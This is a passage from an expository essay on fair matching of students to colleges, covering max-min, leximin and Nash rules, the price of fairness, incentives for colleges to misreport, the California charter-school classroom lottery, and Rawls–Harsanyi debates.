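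Utilitarianism also satisfies the conditions about indifferent individuals and leximax, so these theorems separate it from leximin only by what they assume the planner can compare. But a planner who has numerical utilities for the colleges can presumably compare both levels and gains. Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that the remaining conditions then allow only leximin and rules that rank assignments by total utility whenever the totals differ. These conditions exclude the Nash rule because it depends on where zero is. If both colleges' utilities were 10 higher in every assignment, the first row would have the largest product instead of the fifth.

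### What a higher floor costs

In the running example, the max-min assignment gives the colleges a total of 14 points, 8 fewer than the maximum of 22. The price of fairness is this loss as a share of the maximum, or $(S-F)/S$, where $S$ is the maximum total and $F$ is the total under the fair rule. It is 36 percent for max-min and 18 percent for the Nash assignment.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced this measure in 2011 and proved limits on how high it can be. If $n$ parties could each reach the same utility in their own best outcome, the price of max-min fairness is at most

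$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2},$$

and the price of proportional fairness, which coincides with the Nash rule in their setting, is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}.$$

With two parties, these limits are 11.1 percent for max-min fairness and 8.6 percent for proportional fairness. With ten they are 67 and 47 percent, and with a hundred they are 96 and 81 percent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) lowers the two-party limit for proportional fairness to 6.7 percent, which is the lowest possible. The max-min limit was already the lowest possible.

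The loss of 36 percent is far above 11.1 percent, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the example breaks two of its assumptions. The theorem requires a convex set of possible utilities, meaning the planner can reach any point between two outcomes, for instance by dividing a resource more finely, but students are indivisible. It also assumes equal best outcomes, whereas A can reach 19 and B only 7. The second difference matters more here, because the loss would still be 8 of 22 even if the planner could draw lots between assignments and count expected utilities. B could never expect more than 7, and could expect 7 only if the max-min assignment were certain.

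When the parties' best outcomes are unequal, Cao and colleagues find that the loss in total utility from max-min fairness can be greatest if one party's best outcome is large and everyone else's is very small. This probably matters to a planner with one famous university and many obscure colleges, at least if the utilities are on a common scale.

Bei and colleagues dropped the assumption that goods are divisible. They measured the loss in total utility by dividing the largest possible total by the total under the fair rule. With two agents, this ratio can reach 3/2 for max-min and leximin, while the worst case for the Nash rule is between 27/23 and 5/4. An example like theirs, with two colleges and three students, shows how the ratio for max-min comes close to 3/2.

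| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first college | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Value to the second college | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The utilitarian planner can send students 1 and 2 to the first college and student 3 to the second, giving the colleges utilities of 0.99 and 0.49. The max-min planner must send student 1 to one college and students 2 and 3 to the other, giving each college 0.50. This raises the lower utility by 0.01 but reduces the total from 1.48 to 1.00.

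The ratio in the running example is 22/14, or about 1.57. It can slightly exceed 3/2 because A values the four students at 26 in total and B values them at 10, whereas Bei and colleagues assume equal totals. If the planner rescaled the utilities to make the totals equal, the max-min choice would be one of the assignments with 13 and 5, and the loss would be about 6 percent. Much of the 36 percent loss therefore comes from A's larger numbers.

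The price of fairness can grow in proportion to the number of agents, even after rescaling. Suppose ten colleges have one place each. College 1 values only student 1, at 1. College 2 values student 1 at 0.99 and student 2 at 0.01, college 3 values student 2 at 0.99 and student 3 at 0.01, and so on. If colleges 2 to 10 each get their favourite student, the total is 8.91 and college 1 gets nothing. Every college gets something only if student 1 goes to college 1, student 2 to college 2, and so on, which gives nine colleges 0.01 each and lowers the total to 1.09. Max-min, leximin and the Nash rule all choose this second assignment. With divisible goods, the worst-case price of fairness for the Nash rule grows only as fast as the square root of the number of agents.

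These are worst cases, and there is evidence that typical cases are milder. Glazner and Leshem also prove that, for independent random values, the price of max-min fairness tends to zero as the market grows. In one version of the result, the numbers of agents and goods grow together, and very high values must be impossible or sufficiently rare. In the other, only the number of goods grows, and the values need only have a finite mean and variance. The result holds for every max-min allocation, including the least efficient. Roughly, in a large market the planner can find goods for each agent that the agent values almost as highly as anyone values any good.

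Most colleges want the same strong applicants, but these shared preferences alone don't make max-min fairness reduce total utility. If all the colleges had identical additive values, every assignment that placed all the students would have the same total, so the worst-off college's utility could be raised without lowering the total. The total falls substantially when max-min fairness requires assigning a student to the worst-off college even though she would add much more to another.

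Conversely, following another criterion, such as the Nash rule, can reduce the lowest utility. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) measures this loss. In the running example, the lowest utility falls from 7 to 6 under the Nash rule and to 3 when the planner maximises the sum. The Nash rule can cause a much larger fall, since it ranks utilities of 100 and 1 above utilities of 9 and 9.

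### Tiny gains and large losses

The main objection to max-min and leximin is that a tiny gain to the worst-off college outweighs any loss to the others. The case in which B lost a full point so that college C could gain 0.01 was a mild example. The ten-college case becomes a harsher one if college 1 values student 1 at only 0.01. The planner can then either leave college 1 with nothing and give the other nine 0.99 each, or give all ten 0.01. Max-min and leximin both require the second option, so college 1 gains 0.01 and the other nine lose 0.98 each.

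Hammond equity looks milder than it is because it applies to only two parties at a time. Suppose college 1 is at 0 and the other nine are at 0.99. Hammond equity implies that raising college 1 by 0.001 while lowering one of the others to 0.01 is an improvement, because college 1 is still the poorer of the two. After the same step for each of the other eight, college 1 is at 0.009 and the rest are at 0.01. By strong Pareto, raising college 1 to 0.01 is a further improvement. So anyone who accepts Hammond equity for pairs and ranks outcomes consistently has to accept the sacrifice of all nine. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows more generally that, if levels of welfare are comparable, a standard of equity for conflicts between two people extends to all social choices. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves call the principle extremist, and mention "cogent examples" against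 it by John Harsanyi.

A defender of leximin can answer that calling a gain "tiny" and a loss "large" assumes that the two are comparable. If the planner knows only which college is worse off, it is meaningless to say that a gain of 0.01 is smaller than a loss of 0.98. This is a good answer where it applies, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a college whose utility is a sum of exam scores. D'Aspremont and Gevers also doubt that a planner who can compare levels would be unable to compare gains. The defender could add that maximising average utility frequently leaves one or more colleges with utility close to zero, as Yiepnou Nana and colleagues report. That is a reason to protect the worst-off college, but not to do so however much the other colleges lose.

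The Nash rule looks like a natural compromise. In the running example, it gives B three of the four points that max-min would give it, but loses only half as much total utility. Cao and colleagues mention a study of the American heart transplant system by Hasankhani and Khademi (2022), which also found a smaller loss under proportional fairness than under max-min. Chen and colleagues describe a weighted version, $\prod_c U_c(\mu(c))^{w_c}$, for parties that represent groups of different sizes, which could suit a planner with both large and small colleges.

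But the compromise fails when an assignment would give a college zero utility. In the altered ten-college case, the Nash planner also gives every college 0.01, because any other assignment has a product of zero. If college 1 valued student 10 at 0.001 instead of 0, the Nash planner would leave it with student 10 and give the others their favourites. It seems wrong that a difference of 0.001 in one college's valuation should change the outcome for every college.

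The planner could instead maximise the sum subject to a floor, choosing a level $t$ and solving

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_c U_c(\mu(c)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_c(\mu(c)) \ge t \ \text{ for every college } c.$$

In the running example, a floor of 3 does not reduce total utility. Any floor above 3 and up to 6 reduces it by 4 points, so the planner might as well choose 6, which leaves only the assignment with 12 and 6. Raising the floor from 6 to 7 reduces the total by another 4 points, and no assignment meets a floor above 7. In the altered ten-college case, a floor of 0.01 removes 8.81 of the 8.91 points, and the planner can see this loss and decline to set the floor.

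A drawback of this method is that someone must choose $t$. A college just below the floor gets absolute priority over one just above it, and any particular number may be hard to defend. Max-min avoids the choice by always setting the floor as high as possible. But if a planner trusts the numbers enough to add them up, it seems more reasonable to choose a floor after seeing how much each level reduces total utility than to commit in advance to the highest one, however large the reduction.

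## Can colleges' utilities be compared, and can a college gain by misreporting them?

A floor of 6 for both colleges makes sense only if a 6 means roughly the same level of success on A's scale as on B's. But the model allows A to rate its applicants out of 100 and B out of 10. The planner also has to get the utilities from the colleges, which may know how the planner will use them.

### What each rule needs to compare

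The economist Amartya Sen gave the standard account of utility comparisons in 1970. A utility scale is partly arbitrary, like a temperature scale, and a ranking of outcomes shouldn't depend on the arbitrary part. Ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities requires the colleges' scales to share a common unit, while ranking them by max-min requires utility levels to be comparable across colleges.

Sen also proved that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies to numerical utilities if each college may choose both its own unit and its own zero. Any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions then makes one party a dictator. The Nash product, which doesn't depend on the units, avoids this by fixing the zero. A fixed zero is fairly natural here, since a college with no students can have a utility of 0.

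Suppose B multiplies all its values by ten, perhaps because it has switched from marks out of ten to marks out of 100.

| Students at A | Students at B | Utilities of A and B | Lowest | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 19, 30 | 19 | 49 | 570 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 14, 40 | 14 | 54 | 560 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 13, 50 | 13 | 63 | 650 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 13, 50 | 13 | 63 | 650 |
| 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 12, 60 | 12 | 72 | 720 |
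| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 7, 70 | 7 | 77 | 490 |

The max-min planner now assigns students 1 and 2 to A, and the utilitarian planner assigns them to B, the reverse of their earlier choices. Larger numbers make B look well off, so the max-min planner is less inclined to favor it. They also make students look more valuable at B, so the utilitarian planner is more inclined to send them there. The Nash planner still chooses the fifth row.

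A planner may know the exchange rate between two scales only roughly. Sen suggested accepting a comparison of totals if it holds for every rate in the plausible range. Suppose a point on B's scale is worth between half a point and two points on A's. The original utilitarian choice holds throughout this range and changes only if B's values are multiplied by more than 7/3. The max-min choice changes within it, once B's values grow by more than a sixth, so in this example max-min requires a more accurate scale than the sum does.

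### Choosing a common scale

The planner could divide each college's utility by that of the best set of students it could get within its quota, which is worth 19 to A and 7 to B. The planner could also score each set as one divided by its rank for the college, or divide each college's utility by its quota. The table shows the resulting choices in the running example, using the original utilities of A and B. For the rank scores, each college ranks its six possible pairs of students.

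| Scale | Max-min choice | Utilitarian choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 7, 7 | 19, 3 |
| Value per place | 7, 7 | 19, 3 |
| Share of best attainable set | 13, 5 | 12, 6 |
| One divided by rank | 13, 5 | 19, 3 or 7, 7 |

Dividing each college's utility by that of its best attainable set removes differences in units, but it can also hide a real disadvantage. If the original utilities were comparable, B's maximum of 7 is such a disadvantage, yet B counts as fully satisfied on this scale when it reaches 7. Max-min then gives B 5 instead of 7. The scale also favours selective colleges, because a college that likes nearly all applicants equally will get a high share of its maximum whatever happens and so will rarely have priority.

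Ranks don't measure how strongly a college prefers one set of students to another. A college's score halves when it gets its second choice instead of its first, even if it barely distinguishes between them. Yiepnou Nana and colleagues add a diversity bonus to such a score, with a weight that can differ between colleges, which also makes scores hard to compare. A college with a weight of 1 scores 1.1 for a fully mixed class that it ranks tenth. A college with a weight near 0 scores about 1 for its favourite class, so max-min treats the second college as worse off.

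The choice of scale also affects how the planner treats large and small colleges. Suppose a large college has 200 places, a small one has 100, and each of 240 students is worth 1 to either. If the planner measures utility by total value, max-min fairness fills the small college and sends the remaining 140 students to the large one. If the planner uses value per place, it sends 160 to the large college and 80 to the small one, so that both are 80 percent full. Value per place seems fairer if an empty place matters equally wherever it is, and total value seems fairer if small colleges struggle to survive.

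Rank scores tend to favour large colleges under max-min, because a large college has many more possible classes to rank. With 20 applicants, a college with one place can't score below 1/20 if it fills that place. A college with ten places has 184,756 possible classes of ten. It might get its hundredth choice, which could be almost as good as its first, and score only 1/100.

Sometimes there is an obvious physical scale for comparing utilities. *Teacher transfers* (2025) studies an Indian law that requires moving teachers from schools with a surplus to schools with a deficit, both measured against a desired ratio of students to teachers. The aim is to equalise the deficits, which the planner can count in missing teachers. The planner doesn't have to ask schools how badly off they feel, but still has to decide whether a shortage of two teachers is equally serious in a small school and a large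 one.

### How a college gains by misreporting

In the running example, suppose B is truthful but A reports values of 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, a tenth of its true ones. If A gets students 1 and 2, the planner sees utilities of 1.9 for A and 3 for B. Every other assignment gives A a reported utility below 1.9, so max-min gives A those two students. A's true utility rises from 7 to 19, while B's falls from 7 to 3.

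A would also gain from a smaller lie. If it scales all its reported values down to less than six sevenths of the true ones, it gets a true utility of at least 12, and below about 21 percent it gets 19. The scaling preserves A's ranking of students and the ratios between their values, so the lie may be hard to distinguish from strict marking.

If B also reports a tenth of its values, the planner returns to the original assignment, and each college again has a reason to report lower values. Underreporting has a limit, because a college that reports zero for everyone gives the planner no reason to send it any students. Under the utilitarian rule, colleges have an incentive to exaggerate. If B reports ten times its true values, it gets students 1 and 2, and its true utility rises from 3 to 7.

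Dividing each college's utility by that of its best attainable set cancels out any such change of unit, but a college can still gain by lying about its relative values. If both colleges are honest, max-min on these scaled utilities gives A a true utility of 13. Suppose instead that A claims to value students 1 and 3 equally and the others at nothing. Then only that pair appears to give A more than half of its best attainable utility. Assigning the pair to A leaves B with 4/7 of its best, which is also more than half, so the planner chooses this assignment and A's true utility rises to 14.

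A college can also gain by misreporting under the Nash rule, even though the units each college uses don't affect the rule's choice. If A reports its true values for students 1 and 2 but zero for students 3 and 4, giving A the first two students yields a product of 19 × 3 = 57. The assignment chosen under honest reports now yields 9 × 6 = 54, so the rule gives A students 1 and 2 instead, raising its true utility from 12 to 19.

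A college might not know enough about the others' reports to find a profitable lie. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, Psomas and Verma (2022) study lies that don't require this knowledge. They call a rule obviously manipulable if some misreport gives an agent a better worst possible or best possible outcome than telling the truth. In their model, agents with additive values divide a set of goods without quotas, and each agent's values sum to 1.

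They prove that any rule that always maximises the lowest utility is obviously manipulable, as is any rule that always maximises the product of utilities, even if the rules randomise. An honest agent may, in the worst case, receive only its least favourite good. If it claims to want only its favourite, the planner must give it that good to keep its reported utility above zero. The utilitarian rule is obviously manipulable with two agents, but not with three or more if it breaks ties suitably.

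### Misreporting under stable procedures

Deferred acceptance uses only the colleges' rankings of individual students, so changing the units of a college's utilities doesn't affect the assignment. In the running example, neither college could gain by misreporting, since A already gets its favourite pair and B can't attract students away from A. But Roth proved in 1985 that no stable procedure makes truth-telling a dominant strategy (at least as good as any other strategy, whatever everyone else reports) for every college. The proof assumes responsive preferences and uses an example with three colleges and four students.

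College X has two places, and Y and Z have one each. X and Y rank the students Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan, while Z ranks them Cara, Ann, Ben, Dan. The students' preferences are as follows.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Z | X | Y |
| Ben | Y | X | Z |
| Cara | X | Z | Y |
| Dan | X | Y | Z |

If everyone is truthful, the only stable assignment gives every student their first choice. X gets Cara and Dan, its two least preferred students.

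Now X claims that only Ben and Dan are acceptable. When X rejects Cara, she applies to Z, which drops Ann for her. Ann applies to X, which rejects her, and then to Y, which drops Ben for her. Ben then applies to X, which accepts him. X now has Ben and Dan, which it prefers to Cara and Dan. Y and Z also gain, because each gets its favourite student, while Ann, Ben and Cara lose their first choices. This assignment is the only stable one for the reported preferences, so every stable procedure produces it.

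If every college has one place, a procedure that picks the stable assignment best for colleges makes truth-telling a dominant strategy for them. If colleges have more than one place, no stable procedure can make truth-telling dominant for them, though deferred acceptance in which students apply still makes it dominant for students.

Still, max-min seems much easier to manipulate than stable procedures. A gained under max-min just by marking its applicants more harshly, whereas X had to foresee a chain of rejections through two other colleges to gain under a stable procedure. Psomas and Verma cite a 2020 result by Troyan and Morrill that stable mechanisms in two-sided matching are not obviously manipulable.

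### Yes-or-no preferences

Leximin can rule out gains from misreporting if preferences are simple enough. In *Random Matching Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004) study matching in which each participant finds a possible partner either acceptable or unacceptable, and is indifferent between all acceptable partners. The planner chooses a lottery over matchings, and a participant's utility is the probability of getting an acceptable partner. Applying leximin to these probabilities gives a rule that is group strategyproof for each side, meaning that no group of participants on the same side can all benefit by misreporting.

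Everyone's utility now runs from 0 to 1, so a participant can't manipulate the rule by changing units. Under the theorem, a participant also can't gain by rejecting some acceptable partners to appear needier, or by accepting bad ones to have more possible partners. The planner still compares participants' utilities, since the rule treats a 50 percent chance of success as equally good for everyone.

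These are one-to-one matchings, and a college usually wants more than one student. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2020) uses a closer model, in which utilities are submodular and each extra item adds either 0 or 1 to an agent's utility. This would fit a college that counts the acceptable students it admits, up to its quota. The paper's rule is deterministic and makes truth-telling a dominant strategy. It allocates as many useful items as possible, and for every number $k$, the $k$ worst-off agents together have at least as much utility as in any other allocation, which implies leximin. A fixed priority order among the agents breaks ties.

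The rule never gives an agent an item that adds nothing to its utility, so some items may go unallocated. In admissions, a student could be left without a place because no college with room finds her acceptable. In the running example, if both colleges find everyone acceptable, all six full assignments give each college a utility of 2. The rule is then truthful, but it can't help the college that would get the weaker students, because it doesn't account for differences in quality.

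Barman and Verma (2021) prove in *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* that this rule is also group strategyproof. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) extends this result to a class of rules that give agents different weights, which might suit a planner with both large and small colleges.

Truthfulness is much harder to achieve if agents even slightly prefer some acceptable items to others. Babaioff and colleagues consider agents who value each item they want between 1 and $1+\epsilon$. In this setting, no deterministic truthful rule can allocate every wanted item and guarantee at least one to any agent that reports wanting as many items as there are agents. They recover truthfulness in expectation by holding back one or two items at random and allocating them separately, so that an agent that lies about which items it wants risks losing one.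 Their proof requires $\epsilon < 1/(nm^3)$ for $n$ agents and $m$ items, which is one ten-millionth for ten agents and 100 items.

### Classrooms for charter schools in California

The classroom project by Kurokawa and colleagues applied leximin with yes-or-no preferences to a practical problem. California law requires school districts to share public school facilities fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. The law doesn't define "fairly". In May 2014, an official who allocated spare classrooms for a large district contacted the researchers after reading about fair division in the *New York Times*. The researchers keep the district's name confidential.

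In their model, each charter school reports how many classrooms it needs and which public schools it would accept as a site. It has a utility of 1 if it gets all its classrooms at one acceptable site, and 0 otherwise. Splitting a school between sites doesn't count, because charter schools had always declined such offers. A site can host several charter schools if it has enough rooms. The planner chooses a lottery over the possible assignments by applying leximin to the schools' chances of success.

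Suppose site a has one spare room and site b has two. Schools 1, 2 and 3 need one room each, and school 4 needs two. School 1 accepts only a, school 2 accepts either site, and schools 3 and 4 accept only b. Schools 3 and 4 can't both fit at b, so at least one of them has a chance of no more than 1/2. Leximin gives each of them exactly 1/2. When school 3 gets a room at b, school 2 can take the other and school 1 can have a. When school 4 fills b, schools 1 and 2 have equal chances of getting a. Schools 1 and 2 therefore each get a room with probability 3/4.

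Kurokawa and colleagues prove that the rule is proportional, as well as Pareto optimal, envy-free and group strategyproof. Envy-freeness means that no school would rather have another school's lottery. Proportionality means that with $n$ schools, each has at least a $1/n$ chance of success. The planner could achieve this by offering all the rooms to one school chosen at random, and leximin can't have a lower minimum because it makes the lowest chance as high as possible.

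The proof of group strategyproofness uses the fact that, under leximin, the planner can't improve a school's chances without hurting some school that was no better off. Suppose a group lies and every member gains. Among all schools that gain from the lie, let A be the one with the lowest chance under the honest lottery. Some school that was no better off than A under that lottery must then lose. Among these losing schools, let B be the one with the lowest chance under the new lottery. Returning to the honest lottery would help B without hurting any school whose new chance is at or below B's. The new lottery therefore wasn't leximin for the reported preferences, which is a contradiction.

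A school can still misreport its needs to help another school. In one example, a school that needs two rooms reports needing three. Its own chance stays at 1/4, but another school's rises from 1/2 to 5/8, and the chances of three others fall.

The paper also identifies four conditions under which these results hold more generally. The most demanding is that no other possible utility function would give a party more utility from what it receives. This holds for the classrooms, because a school that gets what it asked for has the highest possible utility. It fails for colleges with graded values. In the running example, students 3 and 4 are worth 7 to A, but they could be worth more to a college with different values.

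A fair lottery can leave classrooms empty. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that leximin fills, on average, at least a quarter of the largest number of rooms that any assignment could fill. They conjecture that the true bound is one half, which held in millions of random cases. The bound can't be higher than one half. Suppose a site has 20 rooms, one school needs all 20, and ten others need 11 each. Only one school can fit at a time, and each has a 1/11 chance, so about 11.8 rooms are used on average. In larger examples of the same kind, the share of rooms used falls towards one half.

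There is no such guarantee for the number of schools served. If a site has ten rooms, and ten schools need one room each while 100 schools need all ten, a proportional rule serves fewer than two schools on average, even though the site could hold ten at once. A planner could instead serve as many schools as possible. With random tie-breaking, this rule is still strategyproof and envy-free, but a school that needs many rooms may have no chance of being served.

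In simulations based on the district's data, leximin did far better than these worst cases. The researchers generated 500 cases for each number of schools they tested, up to 300 charter schools, more than any American district has. On average, the number of schools served and the number of rooms filled were each at least 98 percent of the maximum possible. The 300-school cases took a little over three minutes each. But the simulations had between five and 20 possible sites for every charter school, so there was probably less competition than in a system where every college wants the same students.

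The lottery protects each school's chances, but some schools may still get nothing. If a planner used such a rule to assign students to colleges, every college could be guaranteed a reasonable chance of an acceptable class, though it might not get one in a particular year.

In January 2015 the district asked charter schools for formal lists of acceptable sites, intending to compare the rule's results with assignments made by staff. The district ended the collaboration in April, and the researchers say they don't know why. Their contact put them in touch with the Los Angeles district, but they were still hoping for an evaluation when the journal version appeared in 2018. They had also found that calling the method a "lottery" made it easier to understand but raised legal objections, although many charter schools admit their own pupils by lottery.

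## Is this Rawls's principle, and what happens to the students?

Yiepnou Nana and colleagues call the max-min rule for colleges Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) proposed two principles for a just society. The first gives everyone the same basic rights and liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they come with positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle. Shenoy and Martin set out its lexical form, which is leximin with groups of people in place of colleges.

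Rawls supports his principles with a thought experiment, the "original position", in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or social standing. He thinks people who see each other as equals would be unlikely to accept worse prospects for some just so that others gain more in total.

### What the difference principle applies to

| | Difference principle | Max-min rule for colleges |
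|---|---|---|
| What it judges | The basic structure of society | One assignment of students |
| Whose position counts | Representative persons | Colleges |
| Measure of how well off they are | Primary goods | Each college's utility for its students |
| What takes priority over it | Equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity | Quotas and one place per student |

Rawls treats the basic structure as the main subject of justice. It consists of the major institutions that together shape people's life prospects, such as the constitution and the economic system. A representative person is a typical member of a social group, such as unskilled workers. Primary goods are things people can use whatever their aims, including rights, opportunities, income and wealth.

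A college's utility measures something different, which is how satisfied the college is with its class. B can have a utility of 3 even if everyone who works or studies there is well off. Rawls also ranks open access to positions above helping the worst-off group, so he would not let a society help that group by closing positions to people because of their talent. The max-min planner does keep students 1 and 2 out of A because they are the strongest applicants.

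A national admissions system might well belong to the basic structure. If it does, we would apply the difference principle by judging the system by what it does for the least advantaged people over their lives. That could be a reason to support a college in a poor region or to admit more poor students to A, but it would not make B's utility matter for its own sake.

### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's answer

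The economist John Harsanyi rejected max-min as a basic principle for both personal choices and morality, though he thought it a useful approximation in fields such as optimal taxation. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) begins with a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York, where the person already lives, and an excellent job that requires a flight to Chicago. The worst possible outcome is a plane crash, so a person who judges each option by its worst outcome must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi concludes that rational people in the original position would not choose this way. He assumes they would have an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, and would therefore choose the society with the highest average utility.

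The same reasoning would lead colleges to reject the max-min rule in the running example. A college with an equal chance of being A or B would expect a utility of 11 from the stable assignment and 7 from the max-min assignment.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answers that the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty and the maximin criterion for distribution are "two very different things", and he defends the criterion without relying on the rule. This is a fair answer to the example of the two jobs, because a planner can give priority to the worst-off without being unreasonably cautious about flying.

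Harsanyi's other examples are about distribution, so they are harder to answer. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, though it would do the other patient much more good. In another, a society can either teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person or give a severely disabled person training that would help only trivially. The difference principle requires training the disabled person.

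Rawls replied that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", not meant for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients or "a university its students". Harsanyi found this defence inept because the same kinds of questions arise on a large scale. A country must decide whether its health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and the decision may affect several hundred thousand people. He also asked how many people it takes for a different principle to apply, if scale matters morally.

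Rawls could say that the difference is in what the principle judges, not in how many people are involved. But a health service is surely one of a society's major institutions, so Harsanyi's larger example still counts against Rawls.

Rawls gives little support to the max-min rule for colleges. If his limits on the principle are sound, the principle doesn't apply to a single year's admissions, and if they aren't, Harsanyi's objections apply to admissions as well.

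One disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi is more awkward for the college rule than for Rawls. Rawls connects the difference principle with Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi answers that we treat someone as a means only if we use his body or abilities to serve others without proper concern for his own interests, and that denying him a resource doesn't do this. The max-min planner comes close to doing it when it sends students 1 and 2 to B because B benefits from their abilities, and gives no weight to their wish to attend A. The students can refuse, but the planner has nothing else to offer them.

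### Should a college count at all?

The best reason to count a college's utility is that it can stand in for the interests of people the model leaves out. If B is the only college in a remote region, its utility may be a rough guide to how many teachers and doctors the region will have. It may also matter to future students. A college's reputation depends partly on the jobs its graduates get, so a stronger class now could bring better applicants later. New Indian engineering colleges can't escape their poor reputations, a pattern that Narang and colleagues call a "vicious self-reinforcing hierarchy".

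This argument supports a temporary advantage for promising new colleges, but not permanent, absolute priority for whichever college has the lowest utility. The max-min rule treats a good college that students overlook the same as a bad one that they sensibly avoid, and would send strong students to both. A planner concerned about a region's supply of doctors would do better to measure that supply, where possible, than to rely on how the local college rates its entrants. Narang and colleagues themselves warn against being "indiscriminate with the students" to help colleges.

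Research on school choice usually counts only the students. In *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), local regulations set each school's priorities, and only the students' preferences count towards Pareto efficiency. Similarly, Narang and colleagues note that fairness standards in fair division concern the agents who receive items, not the items, so a planner who treats college places as items has no reason to be fair to them.

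Suppose two students would both like to trade places, but the trade would lower one college's utility. A planner who counts only students would allow it, while one who counts colleges should be able to name the people who would lose, perhaps staff, later students or residents of the region. Often there will be such people, but then the college matters because of them, and its utility is useful only to the extent that it reflects their interests.

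### The students in the running example

All four students prefer A, which has two places, so every full assignment gives two students their first choice and two their second. Deferred acceptance sends students 1 and 2 to A, and the max-min rule sends students 3 and 4. All six full assignments are Pareto efficient for the students, since nobody can move to A unless somebody else leaves it.

However, the max-min assignment treats individual students differently. Students 1 and 2 have justified envy, because A values them at 10 and 9 but has admitted students it values at 4 and 3. In the stable assignment, students 3 and 4 also envy the students at A, but their envy is not justified, because A ranks the students it admitted higher.

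The max-min rule can also reward a student for doing badly. Suppose student 1 deliberately fails her entrance exam, so that A values her at only 2 and B at 0.5. Both colleges now rank her last. The planner sends students 1 and 4 to A and students 2 and 3 to B, because this gives each college a utility of 5, while every other assignment leaves some college with 4 or less. Student 1 gets into A, which she would not have done with her true score. Under deferred acceptance, she would have lost her place at A by failing the exam.

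The students as a group do equally well under both rules only because they all want the same college. Suppose instead that students 1 and 2 prefer A, while students 3 and 4 prefer B. The stable assignment then gives all four their first choice. The max-min rule doesn't use students' preferences, so its assignment stays the same and all four get their second choice. If the preferences were reversed, the max-min assignment would happen to give everyone their first choice.

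### Starting from the worst-off student

A planner can apply max-min to students instead of colleges. Galichon, Ghelfi and Henry (2021), in *Stable and Extremely Unequal*, do this in a model where students and schools have aligned interests. A student $i$ who attends school $j$ gets utility $u_{ij}$, and the school's utility is the sum of its students' utilities. Students are never indifferent between two schools, and schools are never indifferent between two students.

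There is then exactly one stable assignment. To find it, the planner matches the student and school with the highest $u_{ij}$, then repeats this with the remaining students and places. The stable assignment therefore maximises the highest utility first, then the second highest, and so on, which is the opposite of leximin.

Their alternative, the max-min-lex algorithm, starts from the bottom:

1. Find the highest level $u^*$ such that every remaining student can have a place worth at least $u^*$ to her.
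2. In an assignment that achieves this, match the student whose utility is exactly $u^*$ with her school.
3. Remove that student and her place, and return to the first step.

Galichon and colleagues illustrate the conflict with stability using two students and two schools with one place each. The following numbers fit their example.

| | School X | School Y |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Student 2 | 2 | 1 |

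The stable assignment sends student 1 to X and student 2 to Y, giving them utilities of 4 and 1. The max-min-lex algorithm swaps them, so student 1 gets 3 and student 2 gets 2. Student 1 and school X are now a blocking pair, because each would get 4 if they were matched, more than either has now.

Galichon and colleagues also model a city as a square with sides of length 1, with students spread evenly around five schools of different sizes. A student's utility is $\sqrt{2}$, the longest possible journey, minus the distance to her school. In the stable assignment, some students live next to their school while others travel almost the whole way across the square. Students near a school take its places, and those on the edges must go wherever there is room. The max-min-lex assignment removes these extremes.

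If students in the running example valued each college as much as it values them, this algorithm would also send students 3 and 4 to A. The worst-off student would have a utility of 3, compared with 1 in the stable assignment. But helping the worst-off student and helping the worst-off school can require different assignments, even when their interests are aligned. Suppose schools X and Y have two places each, and the only two students live near X. They get 9 and 8 from X, but only 2 and 1 from Y. Sending both to X is best for the worst-off student, but it leaves Y empty, so a planner who cares about the worst-off school sends the first student to Y.

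### Using only the students' rankings

Students usually submit rankings rather than utilities, so *Rawlsian Matching* (Afacan and Dur, 2024) measures how badly off someone is by the position of their assignment in their own ranking. Afacan and Dur call an assignment Rawlsian if no other assignment gives the worst-off person a better-ranked option or leaves fewer people that badly off. They find that none of the well-known procedures always produces such an assignment. In the running example, all six full assignments qualify because each gives exactly two students their second choice.

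In *Rawlsian Assignments*, Demeulemeester and Pereyra (2026) extend the idea to lotteries. Each person has some probability of getting their last choice. The rule makes the highest of these probabilities as low as possible, then the second highest, and so on. It then does the same for the probability of getting one of their last two choices, then one of their last three, and so on through the whole ranking. Exactly one set of probabilities satisfies the rule, because if two different sets tied, an even mixture of them would do better. In the running example, the same approach would give each student a one-half chance of a place at A, which seems fairer than giving the places at A to the students the colleges like least.

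Any rule that makes the worst-ranked assignment as good as possible can be unfair to people with unusual tastes. Suppose three families must divide three apartments among themselves.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
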